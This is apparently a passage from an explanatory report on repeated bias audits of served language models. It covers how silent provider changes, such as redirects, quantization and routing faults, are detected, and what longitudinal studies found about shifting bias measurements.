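All these calculations rely on estimated variances, which may be wrong. Kaplan checks the estimates with a *null test*, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan ran this test on 40 combinations of model and settings, using questions about seeking resources and power. The two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 tests, the number expected by chance.

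The auditor of a served model can do something similar with a *replicate run*, which repeats the whole audit after a short interval, perhaps the next day. In the employer's example, the gap should differ by about 0.2 points between two runs with the same names and applications. If it moves from 1.5 to 1.7, the noise estimate looks right. If it moves to 2.4, either the noise is larger than the auditor thought or something changed between runs. Kaplan found that results from the same model could differ by up to 3 points between servers, which repeats on a single server would not have shown.

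A replicate run uses the same 20 names, so it doesn't measure how much the gap would change with 20 others. An auditor who used the replicate run's 0.2 points as the standard error of the gap itself would understate that error by a factor of four.

The auditor should also check that the audit can find a difference when there is one. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known sizes in their tests and confirmed that the measured effects tracked those sizes. Kaplan ran this check by training models on increasing shares of harmful advice. Without such a check, a null result could come from a faulty analysis.

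An auditor can compare two versions of an application more precisely by using the same random seed for both, which cancels some of the noise. A *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices a model makes while writing, so the same prompt and seed should give the same answer.

But the noise floor comes from runs with different seeds, so comparing it with flips between same-seed pairs is misleading. In the pain audit, a Mistral model changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.1% of identical prompts run with different seeds. When the auditors changed the patient's stated race or sex but kept the seed, the decision changed in only 7.6% of pairs, far below the floor. When they changed the seed as well, it changed in 18.8%, slightly above the floor. An auditor should therefore use matching seeds to estimate the gap and different seeds to compare flips with the floor.

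Matching seeds don't help with every served model. In the pain audit, they made no difference for 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed, including every one with reasoning switched on or set to high effort. Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't accept a seed through the service the auditors used. For such models, the auditor can reduce noise only by averaging over more answers.

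## How the model behind a name changes and how to detect it

Once an auditor knows how much the gap varies by chance, a larger change between March and June needs another explanation. If the prompts, identity cues and scoring stayed the same, the provider has probably changed something behind the model identifier. The provider may have replaced or removed the model (product drift) or started serving the same model differently (*version drift*).

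### Redirects and retirements

The model behind an alias can change many times. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) counted ten documented releases behind DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat over nineteen months. Google switched its alias gemini-flash-latest to gemini-3-flash-preview in January 2026 and to gemini-3.5-flash in May, according to its changelog.

Providers also redirect names that don't look like aliases. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on August 13, 2026, and on October 8 it began sending requests for that model to gemini-3.8-flash. It also redirected gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash that day. The changelog contains no earlier notice of either redirect. Software that uses an old name keeps working, so nothing alerts the employer to the switch.

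A retirement is easier to notice, because requests to the old name fail. Sometimes another company still offers the model. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's cloud listed it until September 10. An auditor could use those extra months to compare the old model with its successor, but the other company may serve the old model differently. Microsoft's Azure, for example, runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't have.

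Google has also closed models to new customers without retiring them. Since September 18, 2026, only customers who were already using the Gemini 2.5 models have been able to send them requests. An employer could therefore still be scoring applicants with a model that a newly hired outside auditor can't reach through their own account.

### Changes in how a model runs

*Auditing a Moving Target* found two providers that document version drift. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter an unchanged model's output. Anthropic returned Claude Fable 5 to service on July 1, 2026 with a new safety filter but the same learned parameters. In a hiring tool, a new filter might refuse applications that mention a criminal conviction or a medical condition. If such applications are more common in one group, the gap in outcomes between groups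 of real applicants changes without any change to the model.

A provider can also change the precision of the billions of numbers that make up a model. Storing them with fewer digits, known as *quantization*, makes the model cheaper to run. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI publishes the precision it uses for each model. It serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same model. Quantization better fits the definition of version drift, because the host is still running the same trained model in rounded form, though Abraham and Bucknall class it as a change to the model itself.

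Routing can change the results for only some requests, because providers spread requests over many servers and may not set them all up alike. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite infrastructure errors at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. Suppose 84% of the employer's applications reach normal servers, where the gap is 1.5 points, and 16% reach faulty ones, where it is 7.1:

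0.84 × 1.5 + 0.16 × 7.1 = 2.4

The average gap rises by 0.9 points, although most applicants get the same treatment as before. If the provider instead sends 16% of requests to a cheaper model, the identifier refers to two models, and the requests sent to the cheaper one experience product drift.

### What providers promise

*Auditing a Moving Target* also examined providers' commitments, coding 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and Together AI, which hosts DeepSeek's models. All the pages date from October 29, 2026. These firms' stated minimum notice for retiring a generally available model ranges from none to six months.

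| Firm | Stated minimum notice | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | Gave 3 months for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which shuts down on January 14, 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | Gave 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Still serves claude-fable-5-1 and won't retire it before September 2027 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Removed DeepSeek-V3.1 on May 14, 2026; the documents give no date of notice |
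| Google | None for stable models | Gave 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash, but redirected gemini-3.7-flash on the day it announced the change |

The study could compare promised and actual notice in only two cases, and in both the provider gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's *Deprecations* allows shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it, but OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter notice for gpt-4.1. Two cases don't show that providers usually break these promises, and OpenAI gave the full six months for gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, announcing on October 1, 2026 that it would shut the model down on April 1, 2027.

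The stated periods also have little legal force. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same or that the provider will announce changes, and all of them let the provider change or discontinue the service. Anthropic's 60-day period, for example, appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms, so Anthropic could change it at any time. An OpenAI customer may end the contract if OpenAI materially reduces the functionality, but can't require OpenAI to restore the old model. One person coded the passages with help from a language model, so there is no measure of whether a second coder would have agreed.

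Six months' notice leaves time for at least one more quarterly audit of the old model, but two weeks' notice may not. Notice helps only with product drift. The providers gave dates for redirects and retirements, but OpenAI gives none for its infrastructure changes, so auditors can't tell from its documents whether one happened between March and June.

The model name returned with each answer is only the provider's own statement, so an auditor can't rely on it to tell whether the model has changed. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on how well they disclose changes, and found none that lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one described in its published safety tests. The hosting company Replicate offers stronger evidence by labeling each deployed version with a code computed from its contents. An auditor who records the code can later confirm that the version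 is identical.

Testing the service from outside can raise contractual problems too. Six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking in their terms or have broader clauses against competing products, which could also cover benchmarking. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking, although it had the highest percentage score for disclosure. An employer can reduce this risk by getting the provider's written permission for the audit.

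### Tracking log probabilities

The most sensitive of the cheap methods uses *log probabilities*, which some services return along with the text. Before a model writes each piece of text, or *token*, it calculates a probability for every possible token. These services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. For example, a probability of 0.5 has a log probability of about −0.69. These values show how close other tokens came to being chosen, which the text alone doesn't show. Most updates alter many of a model's parameters at once, so they shift these values even for prompts unrelated to the update.

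Chauvin and colleagues use the shortest prompt they can, the single letter "x", and ask for a one-token reply. They tried 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, improved detection by only about one percentage point.

Identical requests return slightly different token probabilities even when nobody has changed the model. A server processes requests from many customers in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the hardware orders and rounds its calculations. Successive requests may also go to different chips. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove this variation, because temperature affects how the model draws a token after these probabilities have been calculated.

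The auditor therefore compares averages over repeated requests. Suppose the auditor sends "x" ten times in March and ten times in June. For each token i, aᵢ is its average log probability in March and bᵢ its average in June. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the auditor uses the lowest value on that list. With k different tokens, the test statistic is the mean distance between the averages:

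S = (1/k) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

If three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in March and −0.56, −1.11 and −3.15 in June, the distances are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.15, and their mean, S, is 0.10.

A *permutation test* checks whether chance could easily explain an S of 0.10. The auditor pools all 20 replies, splits them at random into two groups of ten, calculates S again, and repeats this many times. If the model hasn't changed, the real split into March and June is equivalent to a random split. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one. If 10 of 1,000 splits reach 0.10, the p-value is 0.01.

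### Accuracy and cost

To test log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They trained some further on 1 to 512 example conversations, added random noise to the parameters of others, and deleted a share of the parameters in the rest. The baselines were accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and model equality testing, which compares longer samples of text.

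In this table, accuracy is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. The cost is for hourly checks over a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Accuracy (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

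The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the overall figures don't firmly establish that log-probability tracking is more accurate than the algebra questions. The difference is clearer for small changes. When the researchers deleted parameters, log-probability tracking reliably detected the loss of one in 1,024, while the algebra questions required a loss of one in 16 and model equality testing required a loss of half. All three methods had difficulty detecting a light form of further training called LoRA, which changes the parameters much less.

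The cost difference makes frequent checks between audits practical. For 14 cents a year, the employer could check its model every hour and learn roughly when it changed, while two full audits show only that something changed between March and June.

### Four months of hourly checks

The researchers then applied the method to the 189 services they had been checking every hour, comparing each set of 24 replies with the next 24. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A shift of 1.0 in a log probability multiplies or divides the probability by about 2.7, so this rule misses small changes.

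They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, and 34 of these affected open-weight models. The companies that host these models choose the software, hardware and numerical precision, and can swap one model for another.

Part of the imbalance comes from the sample, because 152 of the 189 services belonged to companies other than OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, and those companies mainly host open-weight models. But their services also changed more often, with 34 suspected changes in 31.5 combined years of tracking (about 1.1 per service per year), compared with 3 in 11.3 years (about 0.3 per service per year) at OpenAI, xAI and Azure. OpenAI's own 19 services had none.

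Some suspected changes would not have affected an audit. On one service hosted by Chutes, the tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same, probably because only the way the service converts tokens into text had changed.

The main limitation is that most services don't return log probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues tested OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, only 164 of the 710 services they could reach (23%) returned them. These included all the xAI models, several from OpenAI such as the GPT-4.1 series, and many open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. Neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten providers in the field study. Providers can also restrict the feature later. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, so a one-token check is impossible there.

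### Prompts on the border

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which needs only the text of the model's answers. The method uses *border inputs*, the few prompts for which the two most likely tokens are so close to a tie that tiny rounding differences decide which one the model picks. Repeated requests with these prompts return different answers even at temperature 0. A slight change to the model can break the tie, after which the model gives the same answer every time.

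To find border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The researchers used five border inputs per service and sampled each 50 times to record the normal mix of answers. At each later check, they sent each prompt three times and compared the new mix with the old one. They measured the distance between the two mixes as Gao and Kreiss did for pronouns, by taking half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' shares. If a prompt used to give "A" and "The" equally often and now always gives "The", the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

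Three answers to one prompt are too few to detect a model change reliably. If two tokens are exactly tied and the model hasn't changed, all three answers agree by chance a quarter of the time, which gives a distance of 0.5. Otherwise, they split two to one and the distance is 1/6. The average distance for such a prompt is therefore 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1/6 = 0.25. Averaging over five prompts helps to distinguish this chance variation from a real change. In the field, the researchers also required the average distance to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four days.

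B3IT reached an accuracy of 0.90 on altered versions of nine open-weight models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 inexpensive services and found at least one on 78% of them. They also monitored 53 services from an earlier list once a day for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirms one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

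B3IT may be hard to use on the newest models. It works best at temperature 0, which some recent models don't accept, and Google deprecated its temperature setting in July 2026. Higher temperatures produce more prompts with varying answers, but those prompts react less selectively to a change in the model. Models that reason before answering are also a problem, because B3IT needs the first word of the reasoning, which a service may hide. After a switch to a different model, the auditor has to search for new border inputs, since one model's border inputs are hardly more likely than other prompts to be border inputs for another.

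Neither B3IT nor log-probability tracking is well suited to finding routing faults. If 16% of requests go to faulty servers at random, there is a 59% chance (0.84³) that none of three requests reaches a faulty server. Sending more requests would make reaching one likely, but a few odd answers among many normal ones barely change an average.

### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares samples of ordinary text. In its simulations, a model and a reference version of it each continued 25 short Wikipedia extracts ten times, for up to 50 tokens. For each pair of continuations of the same extract, the test counted the positions that held the same token.

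Two samples from the same model should resemble each other as much as the answers within each sample do. If W₁ and W₂ are the average numbers of matches within the two samples, and B is the average between them, the distance is

W₁ + W₂ − 2 × B

With 12 matches within each sample and 9 between them, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the model hasn't changed, the distance should be close to zero. A permutation test again shows whether the result could be due to chance.

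The test detected a typical case of quantization or watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text) 77.4% of the time. In summer 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. One service, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B, was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Later work found the test less reliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), it detected quantization of a smaller model less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is no better than the false-alarm rate at the usual significance level. According to the same paper, differences in serving software can also make two services running the same model look like they run different ones. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this with a test that allows for normal variation in how companies run a model. The test calculates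 how unlikely each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, and flags the service only if there are more unlikely answers than normal settings produce. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model, which rules out models such as GPT or Claude.

Differences in software matter less in a recurring audit, because the auditor compares a service with its own past answers. A difference caused by new software is then version drift, which the auditor wants to find. Auditors can also run model equality testing on real tasks, which they can't do with the one-token methods. The employer's auditor could compare the written assessments saved in March with new ones for the same applications in June. For text of this kind, *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, which would also show how the writing had changed.

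### Identifying the new model

After detecting a change, the auditor will want to know whether a different model is answering. Each model tends to answer questions such as "Name a color" in the same way over time, and these answers can serve as a fingerprint. *Forty Questions* (2026) used forty one-word answers to identify which of 94 models had produced them, and was correct 92.5% of the time. It also checked 96 services and found that 92 matched the model they claimed to offer.

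Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use a similar approach to check companies that resell access to other firms' models. They ask a service to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often it picks each option with how often the original provider's model does. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. Most of their tests involved a complete swap of one model for another, which the method usually detected.

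A fingerprint that matches a different known model is strong evidence of product drift. A smaller shift is harder to interpret. Miao and colleagues found that changing the instructions or settings could trigger an alarm even when the model hadn't changed, and they note that a test based only on text can't determine the cause. The auditor should therefore keep the fingerprint questions separate from the hiring instructions and record the settings each time.

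### A changed model and a changed gap

All these methods test whether anything about the service changed, but they don't test whether its bias changed or whether the provider intended the change.

A detector can raise an alarm even when the bias gap an audit measures has not changed. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code, and their test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles. An update meant to improve programming could trigger an alarm on an employer's model while leaving every applicant's score the same. The size of the detected difference is also a poor guide to its effect on a task. When Gao and colleagues compared services on a set of programming tasks, the distance between two services' outputs accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

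The gap can also change without triggering an alarm. For example, a new filter that reacts only to job applications has no effect on the prompt "x". A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and keep answering them with the old model, although Chauvin and colleagues think the risk to its reputation would discourage this.

Ordinary quality checks can miss a change in bias, because overall performance can improve while some kinds of case get worse. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) had five versions of GPT-3.5 classify online comments and discussions as toxic or not. In 87.9% of the updates that raised overall accuracy, the newer model got at least one case wrong that the older one had got right. In one of their two datasets, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the cases but 90% of these new errors. Ma and colleagues didn't compare demographic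 groups, but they warn that such uneven changes could make a system less fair even if its overall accuracy holds steady. An employer who checks only that the average score is still about 70 could miss a fall for one group and a matching rise for another. An alarm can prompt an extra audit, but measuring the gap between groups requires the paired applications.

Detectors also can't show whether a change was deliberate. Together AI redirected the Mistral model deliberately, while the errors at Anthropic were accidental. In 2025, the hidden instructions for the version of Grok on X were changed three times, and xAI blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. A change affects applicants' scores in the same way whatever its cause, but the employer needs to know the cause to judge whether the change will last and who should fix it. Only the provider can explain the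 cause, and it may refuse. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

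## What repeated audits have found

A repeated audit shows how the result changed, whereas a change detector shows only that the service changed. In an early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In its best-known test, which asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

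AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputed many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 was getting worse. The first version of the paper behind that conclusion had tested only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's default guess had changed but its ability had not.

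Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, which the figures above include, and the drop remained. The disagreement probably arose because the two groups used different composites. The critics left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, including even numbers. The March version recognised about 70% of the composites in Chen and colleagues' set.

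The change in refusals is more worrying for a bias audit. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-survey questions in March and 23.4% in June, so an auditor comparing its opinions would have lost most of the June data. Chance can't explain changes this large, because when Chen and colleagues asked the same versions again, the answers differed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, as Kaplan notes. But James Zou, one of the three authors, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

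### A venture-capital audit over 13 months

The most detailed repeated audit of bias is in *Auditing a Moving Target* by Mika Facchini, who also analysed the providers' notice periods. Facchini had language models read a start-up pitch, decide whether to invest, and name an amount in euros. The pitch described an AI tool for learning languages, and only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied.

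Each of six groups (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latin American, Kurdish and Roma) had three women's names and three men's, 36 in all. The founder had studied at either an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Combining 36 names with six universities gives 216 founders. Each model assessed every founder 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

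| Date | What Facchini ran | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| September 14, 2025 | 4 models, 1 pitch | 21,600 |
| September 14, 2026 | 6 models, 1 pitch | 32,400 |
| October 18–19, 2026 | 6 models, 6 pitches | 194,400 |

The total is 248,400 calls. The prompt files from the two Septembers are byte-for-byte identical, so a change in wording can't explain a change in the results.

Facchini focused on the extra money that founders from elite universities received, because this effect was large and appeared in every model. Education is not a legally protected characteristic, and an investor might have good reasons to value it. The audit is therefore better evidence of how long a measurement stays accurate than of unfair treatment.

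### The same snapshot a year later

Of the four models from 2025, only OpenAI's dated snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available a year later under the same identifier and by the same route. It invested in every founder on both dates, so only the amounts could differ. In 2025, it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations of the amounts (*Cohen's d*). The table shows all nine effects in the same unit.

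| Effect on the amount | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university, compared with non-elite | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman, compared with man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Latin American name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
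| University in China, compared with the US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in the UK, compared with the US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of all nine effects showed that the pattern had changed between the two Septembers (p = 0.005). The evidence for any single change is weaker. The falls in the elite premium and the French premium are both significant if each of the 5,400 answers counts as independent. But the answers cluster by name, and when Facchini treated the 36 names as the units and corrected for nine comparisons, the p-values rose to 0.585 for the elite premium and 0.131 for the French premium. Several moderate changes can add up to clear evidence of a change even if none is clear alone. However, the joint test was a standard clustered test, which can give p-values that are too low when there are few clusters.

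The audit had too few names to determine whether the premium for French founders had changed. With six names per group, and before any correction for multiple comparisons, the smallest changes in the effects of origin that it could reliably detect were about 0.26 to 0.35. The French premium could therefore vanish without the audit being able to confirm it. Facchini also could not show that the premium had stayed the same, because an equivalence test with a limit of 0.20 failed for French names. The test also failed for Han Chinese and Kurdish names and for universities in China. The elite premium passed, so any change in it was probably smaller than 0.20.

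Facchini asked GPT-4o for names typical of each group and did not check what the names suggested to people. Leaving out a single name shifted some effects of origin by up to 0.19 and reversed the sign of at least one effect of origin in 13 of the study's 16 runs of this pitch. The effects that reversed were all small, at 0.10 or less.

The fall in the elite premium came almost entirely from one pair of universities. In 2025, the model gave Harvard founders €29,269 more than Utah founders. A year later, the gap was €17,629. The premiums for Oxford over Sussex (€16,986, then €16,524) and Tsinghua over Harbin (€4,596, then €4,746) hardly changed. Facchini ran this breakdown as an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. But if it is right, an audit that used only British universities would have found almost no change.

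The study can't show whether version drift or product drift changed the results. Facchini's software didn't save the model name returned with each answer in 2025, and OpenAI's usage history no longer covers that period. The only evidence that gpt-4.1 produced the 2025 answers is the code that sent the requests.

### When a successor takes over

For the other three models, an organisation would have had to move to a successor. Facchini compared each of the four 2025 models with the one its provider offered in September 2026. In the table, the figures for the two OpenAI models come from the same day. Those for the other providers' models were taken a year apart, so the differences between them may also reflect anything else that changed in that year.

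| Old and new model | Elite premium (standard deviations) | Elite premium (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 to gpt-5.6-sol | 0.37 to 0.34 | 12,966 to 24,987 |
| gemini-2.0-flash to gemini-3.7-flash | 0.42 to 0.41 | 32,141 to 21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.24 to 0.77 | 31,421 to 75,055 |
| mistral-large-2411 to mistral-large-2512 | 0.23 to 0.51 | 24,084 to 19,691 |

Whether the premium grew depends on the unit. Mistral's premium shrank in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, because the new model's amounts varied much less (the standard deviation fell from €106,000 to €39,000). OpenAI's nearly doubled in euros but fell slightly in standard deviations. An auditor who chose the unit after seeing the results could report a rise or a fall for either provider.

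In all four pairs, a joint test showed that the successor's pattern of effects differed from its predecessor's. Only two individual changes, both in DeepSeek's models, remained significant after correction for all 36 comparisons. These were the rise in the elite premium and a rise in the premium for women from 0.19 to 0.54.

DeepSeek's new model also favoured founders from elite universities in a different way. The old model funded them only slightly more often than others (a gap of 6.8 percentage points), but gave those it funded €30,435 more than other funded founders. The new model funded them much more often (a gap of 33.5 points), and the difference in amounts shrank to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at funded founders would have reported that the gap had fallen by two thirds, although the average gap across all founders had more than doubled.

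Bias among people can move in a similar way. Facchini cites a study of ride-hailing by Mejia and Parker (2021). After the platforms changed what drivers could see about a request, the researchers no longer found discrimination when drivers accepted rides but did find it when drivers cancelled. The employer in the hiring example could likewise miss bias at another stage if it audited only the scores of applicants who reach the interview stage.

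The direction of the elite premium was much more stable than its size or form. It was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch, which covered five providers. With the five additional pitches, for products such as accounting software and a physiotherapy app, it was clearly positive in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. The three exceptions all came from gpt-5.6-sol. For the other five models, the ratio of the largest premium to the smallest across pitches ranged from 1.6 for Claude to 2.7 for Mistral. Facchini always ran the pitches in the same order, so some of that variation may reflect changes during the run.

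Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares the bias, but that an audit result holds only for the date of the audit. This fits the data, but Facchini developed the theory after collecting the results from both Septembers, so they don't independently test it. The October test of other pitches is stronger evidence because Facchini predicted the direction of the premium before running it.

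### Changes within five weeks

The October runs also repeated the original pitch after five weeks. The elite premium hardly changed for gpt-4.1 (0.37 to 0.38), and small rises for Mistral (0.51 to 0.57) and DeepSeek (0.77 to 0.84) were not significant after correction.

Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that remained significant after correction (p = 0.009). In euros, the rise was much larger, from about €37,000 to €71,000, because the amounts had also become more variable. The identifier, the settings and the model name returned with each answer were the same as in September. The first five repetitions in October took 48 minutes and the other twenty took only 18, so Anthropic may have served the two parts of the run differently. With a single repeat per model, Facchini can't tell whether the premium shifted or Claude's results normally vary this much.

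The premium for gpt-5.6-sol halved, from 0.34 to 0.17, but the change was not significant at the level of names. The model's premium had already varied within a single day in September, from 0.27 in the first half of the run to 0.42 in the second. An audit based only on the first half would have reported a premium about a third lower than one based only on the second.

In these results, Claude's premium changed more in five weeks than gpt-4.1's did in a year, so elapsed time is a poor guide to how much a result has changed.

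Daily measurements in one study show that some changes are also temporary. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days, through the websites that ordinary users use. The chatbots rated the long-term effects of 40 actions by American presidents from −5 to +5, and of 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5.

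On five of the seven days from September 15 to 21, 2026, Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral answers. At its highest effort setting, it rated 14.3% of the presidential actions as having no material effect on those five days, compared with 2.5% or less on other days. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and nothing in the interface had indicated a change. Vasilyev chose the five days after seeing the data, but the answers also differed between all the days before the release and all the days after it.

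An audit run on September 15 would have recorded this episode as the model's normal behaviour. Repeating it the next day would have seemed to confirm that result, because September 16 was unusual too.

Mistral's chatbot had one lasting change, which came when the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its interface on September 27. The average size of the ratings fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and the chatbot's stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Despite these shifts, all five configurations ranked the four administrations in the same order over the full month.

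*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models over more than 100 days. According to Vasilyev, it found gradual drift as well as sudden jumps, only some of which coincided with known updates.

### Political answers and stereotypes across generations

Studies of political bias also find that a leaning can weaken without disappearing. In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) gave political questionnaires to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using dated model identifiers and several versions of each prompt. Across 4,000 answers, the newer models appeared less left-leaning but still showed biases and imitated progressive personality profiles. In *Changing Tunes*, Vasilyev reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, questioned weekly for 36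 weeks, drifted slightly to the right, often at the time of a new release, and hedged more.

An audit that compares only a model's average political positions can miss changes in how the model responds to users' identities, which is what a bias audit is meant to measure. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July using the same scripted conversations about abortion, with 50 conversations for each type of user. The average positions were similar, at 5.10 and 4.72, where 0 is the most opposed to abortion. But the two models responded differently to the user's stated politics. Grok 3 had largely agreed with whoever was asking, scoring 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones.

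A decline in stereotyping in one generation of models may not last into the next. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) asked 12 models to invent "diverse user profiles" and collected 10,000 from each. They measured how closely each of four identity traits (name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation) was associated with social class, education, occupation and interests, a total of 16 combinations.

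Their measure is based on *Cramér's V*:

V = √(χ² / (n × m))

Here n is the number of profiles, χ² measures how far the observed counts are from those expected if the two traits were unrelated, and m is one less than the number of categories in the trait with fewer categories. Suppose a model generates profiles of 60 male engineers, 40 male nurses, 40 female engineers and 60 female nurses. If gender and job were unrelated, each count would be 50, so χ² is 4 × 10²/50 = 8 and V is √(8/200) = 0.2. Cao and colleagues rescaled V so that 1 marks the threshold for a large effect.

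| Model | Average of 16 combinations | Ethnicity and occupation | Gender and social class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 1.37 | 0.40 |

The average fell until GPT-4o and then rose above its starting point. The link between gender and social class moved in the opposite direction from the average at each of the last three steps, so an audit of that link alone would have shown an improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The average also varied with model size within a generation. GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, averaged 0.71, so switching to a cheaper version could change a company's result considerably.

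Cramér's V measures the strength of a link but not its direction, so a score could stay the same while one stereotype replaced another. Among the lesbian characters invented by GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 models, an average of 3.7% worked in IT and software. For GPT-5, the figure was 22%, compared with 16% for gay men.

Open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison between generations because each version stays fixed. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on versions of five benchmarks covering fairness, truthfulness and safety. Scores moved by 8.00 percentage points on average between one generation and the next, compared with about 2.22 expected from chance. Almost half of the changes (47.5%) were for the worse.

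Scores on their version of BBQ, the fairness benchmark described earlier, show how irregular the changes were:

| Model line | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 40.8% | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen | 40.7% | 65.0% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 49.7% | 56.2% | 61.3% |
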